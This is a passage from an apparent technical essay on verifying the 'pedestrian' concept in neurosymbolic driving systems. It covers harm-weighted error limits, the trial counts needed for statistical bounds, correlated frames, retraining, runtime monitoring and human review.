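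For the second requirement, developers can search for shortcuts before training, using a check that allows concepts to share a name, and then label the concepts that the rules leave ambiguous. This works on digit tasks, but the BDD-OIA driving rules leave so much ambiguous that the evidence would have to come almost entirely from concept labels.

A developer who uses a pretrained foundation model as the extractor can't rely on this search, because the model learned "pedestrian" from other data and not from the traffic rules. The developer has to get the evidence by testing the concept instead.

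### Setting error limits by harm

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for an error limit, because missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nobody. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 5% of scenes contain a pedestrian. In 10,000 scenes, two extractors might perform as follows:

| Extractor | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| misses 1% of pedestrians, no false alarms | 5 | 0 | 99.95% | 5,000 |
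| misses 0.01% of pedestrians, 0.5% false alarms | 0.05 | 47.5 | 99.52% | 97.5 |

The second extractor makes almost ten times as many errors as the first but causes about a fiftieth of the harm, so a limit on accuracy alone would favour the more harmful extractor.

The weights also depend on which rules use the concept. Mistaking a pedestrian for a red light does no harm under the ordinary stop rule, because the vehicle stops for both, but it could kill someone under an emergency rule that lets an ambulance run red lights. Developers should therefore set the limit based on the most dangerous rule that might use the concept.

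A hazard analysis of the whole vehicle is the best available way to derive the numbers. It can't determine how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision, so someone has to make that judgement and record it.

### How many trials a limit takes

Suppose the limit is one missed pedestrian in 10,000. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

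(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 trials without a miss. One miss raises the number to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

The car's true miss rate also has to be far below the limit for the car to have a good chance of passing. At 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it would complete 30,000 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

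A limit of 1 miss in 10,000 isn't strict. If 1,000 cars each drove ten hours a day and had to react to two pedestrians an hour, they would miss two people a day at that limit.

This arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, and video frames aren't. A camera that records 30 frames a second and films a pedestrian for four seconds produces 120 frames of the same person in the same coat and light. A network that misses this person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. So 30,000 frames may contain only 250 pedestrians. If the network detects each person in either all 120 frames or none, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/250, or 1.2%, which is 120 times the bound calculated by treating all 30,000 frames as independent.

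The correlation is usually less extreme. The standard correction for grouped samples divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at only 0.1, 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 2,300 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.13%. Developers should count encounters with different people, and spread them over different streets, days and cameras.

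Rare conditions require even more testing. Suppose 0.2% of pedestrians use a wheelchair. A test of 30,000 encounters with pedestrians would include about 60 wheelchair users, and detecting all of them would show only that the car misses fewer than 5% of wheelchair users. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take 15 million encounters if wheelchair users appeared at their natural frequency.

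Developers can collect the 30,000 encounters they need faster by seeking out wheelchair users for the test instead of waiting to meet them. But five yes-or-no conditions, such as night or rain, make 32 combinations, and each would need its own 30,000 encounters. Developers are unlikely to collect that much real data for every combination, so they have to collect it for the dangerous ones and accept weaker bounds for the rest.

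### New combinations and changed rules

The fourth requirement is meant to catch the shortcuts that, as Marconato and colleagues note, accuracy alone can't reveal.

A single well-chosen rule can be very effective. Four of the simplified car's groundings also work under the emergency rule, and in all four the "pedestrian" concept is correct in every situation. The remaining ambiguity is whether a red light is also present when there is a pedestrian, which the emergency rule ignores.

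The best available testing tool is a scene generator such as the one behind SDD-OIA, which can produce rare combinations on demand and comes with alternative rules. However, a generated pedestrian may be easier to recognise than a real one, and the tests cover only the rules that testers thought to try. The method also doesn't save much labelling on real recordings, because testers have to know whether a pedestrian was there to know the right decision in an emergency.

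### Doubt, retraining and use on the road

For the fifth requirement, the harm weights suggest when to act. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless slowdown, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a pedestrian in its path exceeds about 0.1%. An extractor that can't assign a probability below that threshold on an empty street would make the car useless. DARPA makes a similar point about military systems, which can't complete their missions if they keep switching to a backup.

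Ensembles such as BEARS are the best available way to estimate uncertainty about concepts when concept labels are scarce, but shields that use measured error rates are better when labels exist. Neither can yet guarantee a warning when a concept is wrong, because ensemble members may all learn the same shortcut and measured error rates may not hold in a new city.

Developers also have to define the fallback carefully, because it may depend on concepts too, as Cruise's decision to pull over did. Slowing down or staying put requires less knowledge of the scene than driving to the kerb.

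Retraining a network can change its concepts without changing its decisions, as van Krieken and colleagues showed with repeated runs on XOR. Concept tests on the old network are therefore poor evidence about the retrained network's concepts. Retraining also isn't guaranteed to remove the defect that prompted it, according to DARPA.

The best way to test a new version of the network is to repeat the full concept test on scenes the developers have never seen, and to inspect every scene on which the old and new versions disagree. Repeated testing makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. A version with a miss rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same 30,000 encounters would also let developers tune the network to them, so each test needs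 new scenes.

Under the 2026 regulation, a system already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The provision leaves unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a framework that links each safety goal to a formal specification, checks the specification while the system runs, and records the result in an audit log. If a specification uses the concept "pedestrian" and takes its value from the car's own extractor, FAME will miss any pedestrian the extractor misses. A specification based on distance and speed, measured by a separate sensor, would avoid this.

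People also need to check a sample of scenes. Suppose reviewers examine 100 independent scenes a day in which the car reported no pedestrian, and find no errors in 300 days. They can conclude that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these reports is wrong. But if only 5% of scenes contain a pedestrian, the car could still be missing about 1 in 500 pedestrians, because most of the reviewed scenes had no pedestrian to miss. Reviewers would find misses much faster by checking scenes in which a second sensor detected something that the extractor did not, although this wouldn't give an unbiased estimate of the miss rate.

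### Is it enough to test the whole car?

One might object that these requirements are unnecessary because a car is safe if it doesn't hit people, whatever its internal concepts mean. ISO defines the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 in terms of undesired behaviour "at the vehicle level". Some driving systems are single neural networks with no named concepts, so testers can judge them only by what they do.

The objection holds for such networks, and for a neurosymbolic car whose rules never change and whose explanations nobody uses. Tests of the whole car are still necessary in every other case. A perfect "pedestrian" concept wouldn't have given Uber's software the goal it lacked, and only a test of the car's behaviour would show that it brakes in time.

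But a behavioural test covers only the rules in force during the test. A pass under the ordinary stop rule is no evidence about the ambulance's emergency rule, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each change to the rules. A car sold with five sets of traffic rules would need 150,000 encounters, 30,000 for each set, to reach 1 in 10,000 on all five. The developer could replay the same 30,000 recordings five times, but someone would have to work out the right decision under each set of rules, which requires knowing where the pedestrians were. Once those positions were marked, comparing them with the extractor's output would take almost no extra work.

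Behavioural tests also don't show whether an explanation is true. A manufacturer makes a claim about the car's concepts when it tells an investigator that the car stopped for a red light, or when it presents a proof that the car stops for every pedestrian. It can avoid having to test those concepts by making no such claims and keeping the rules fixed, but that removes most of the reasons for building a neurosymbolic car.
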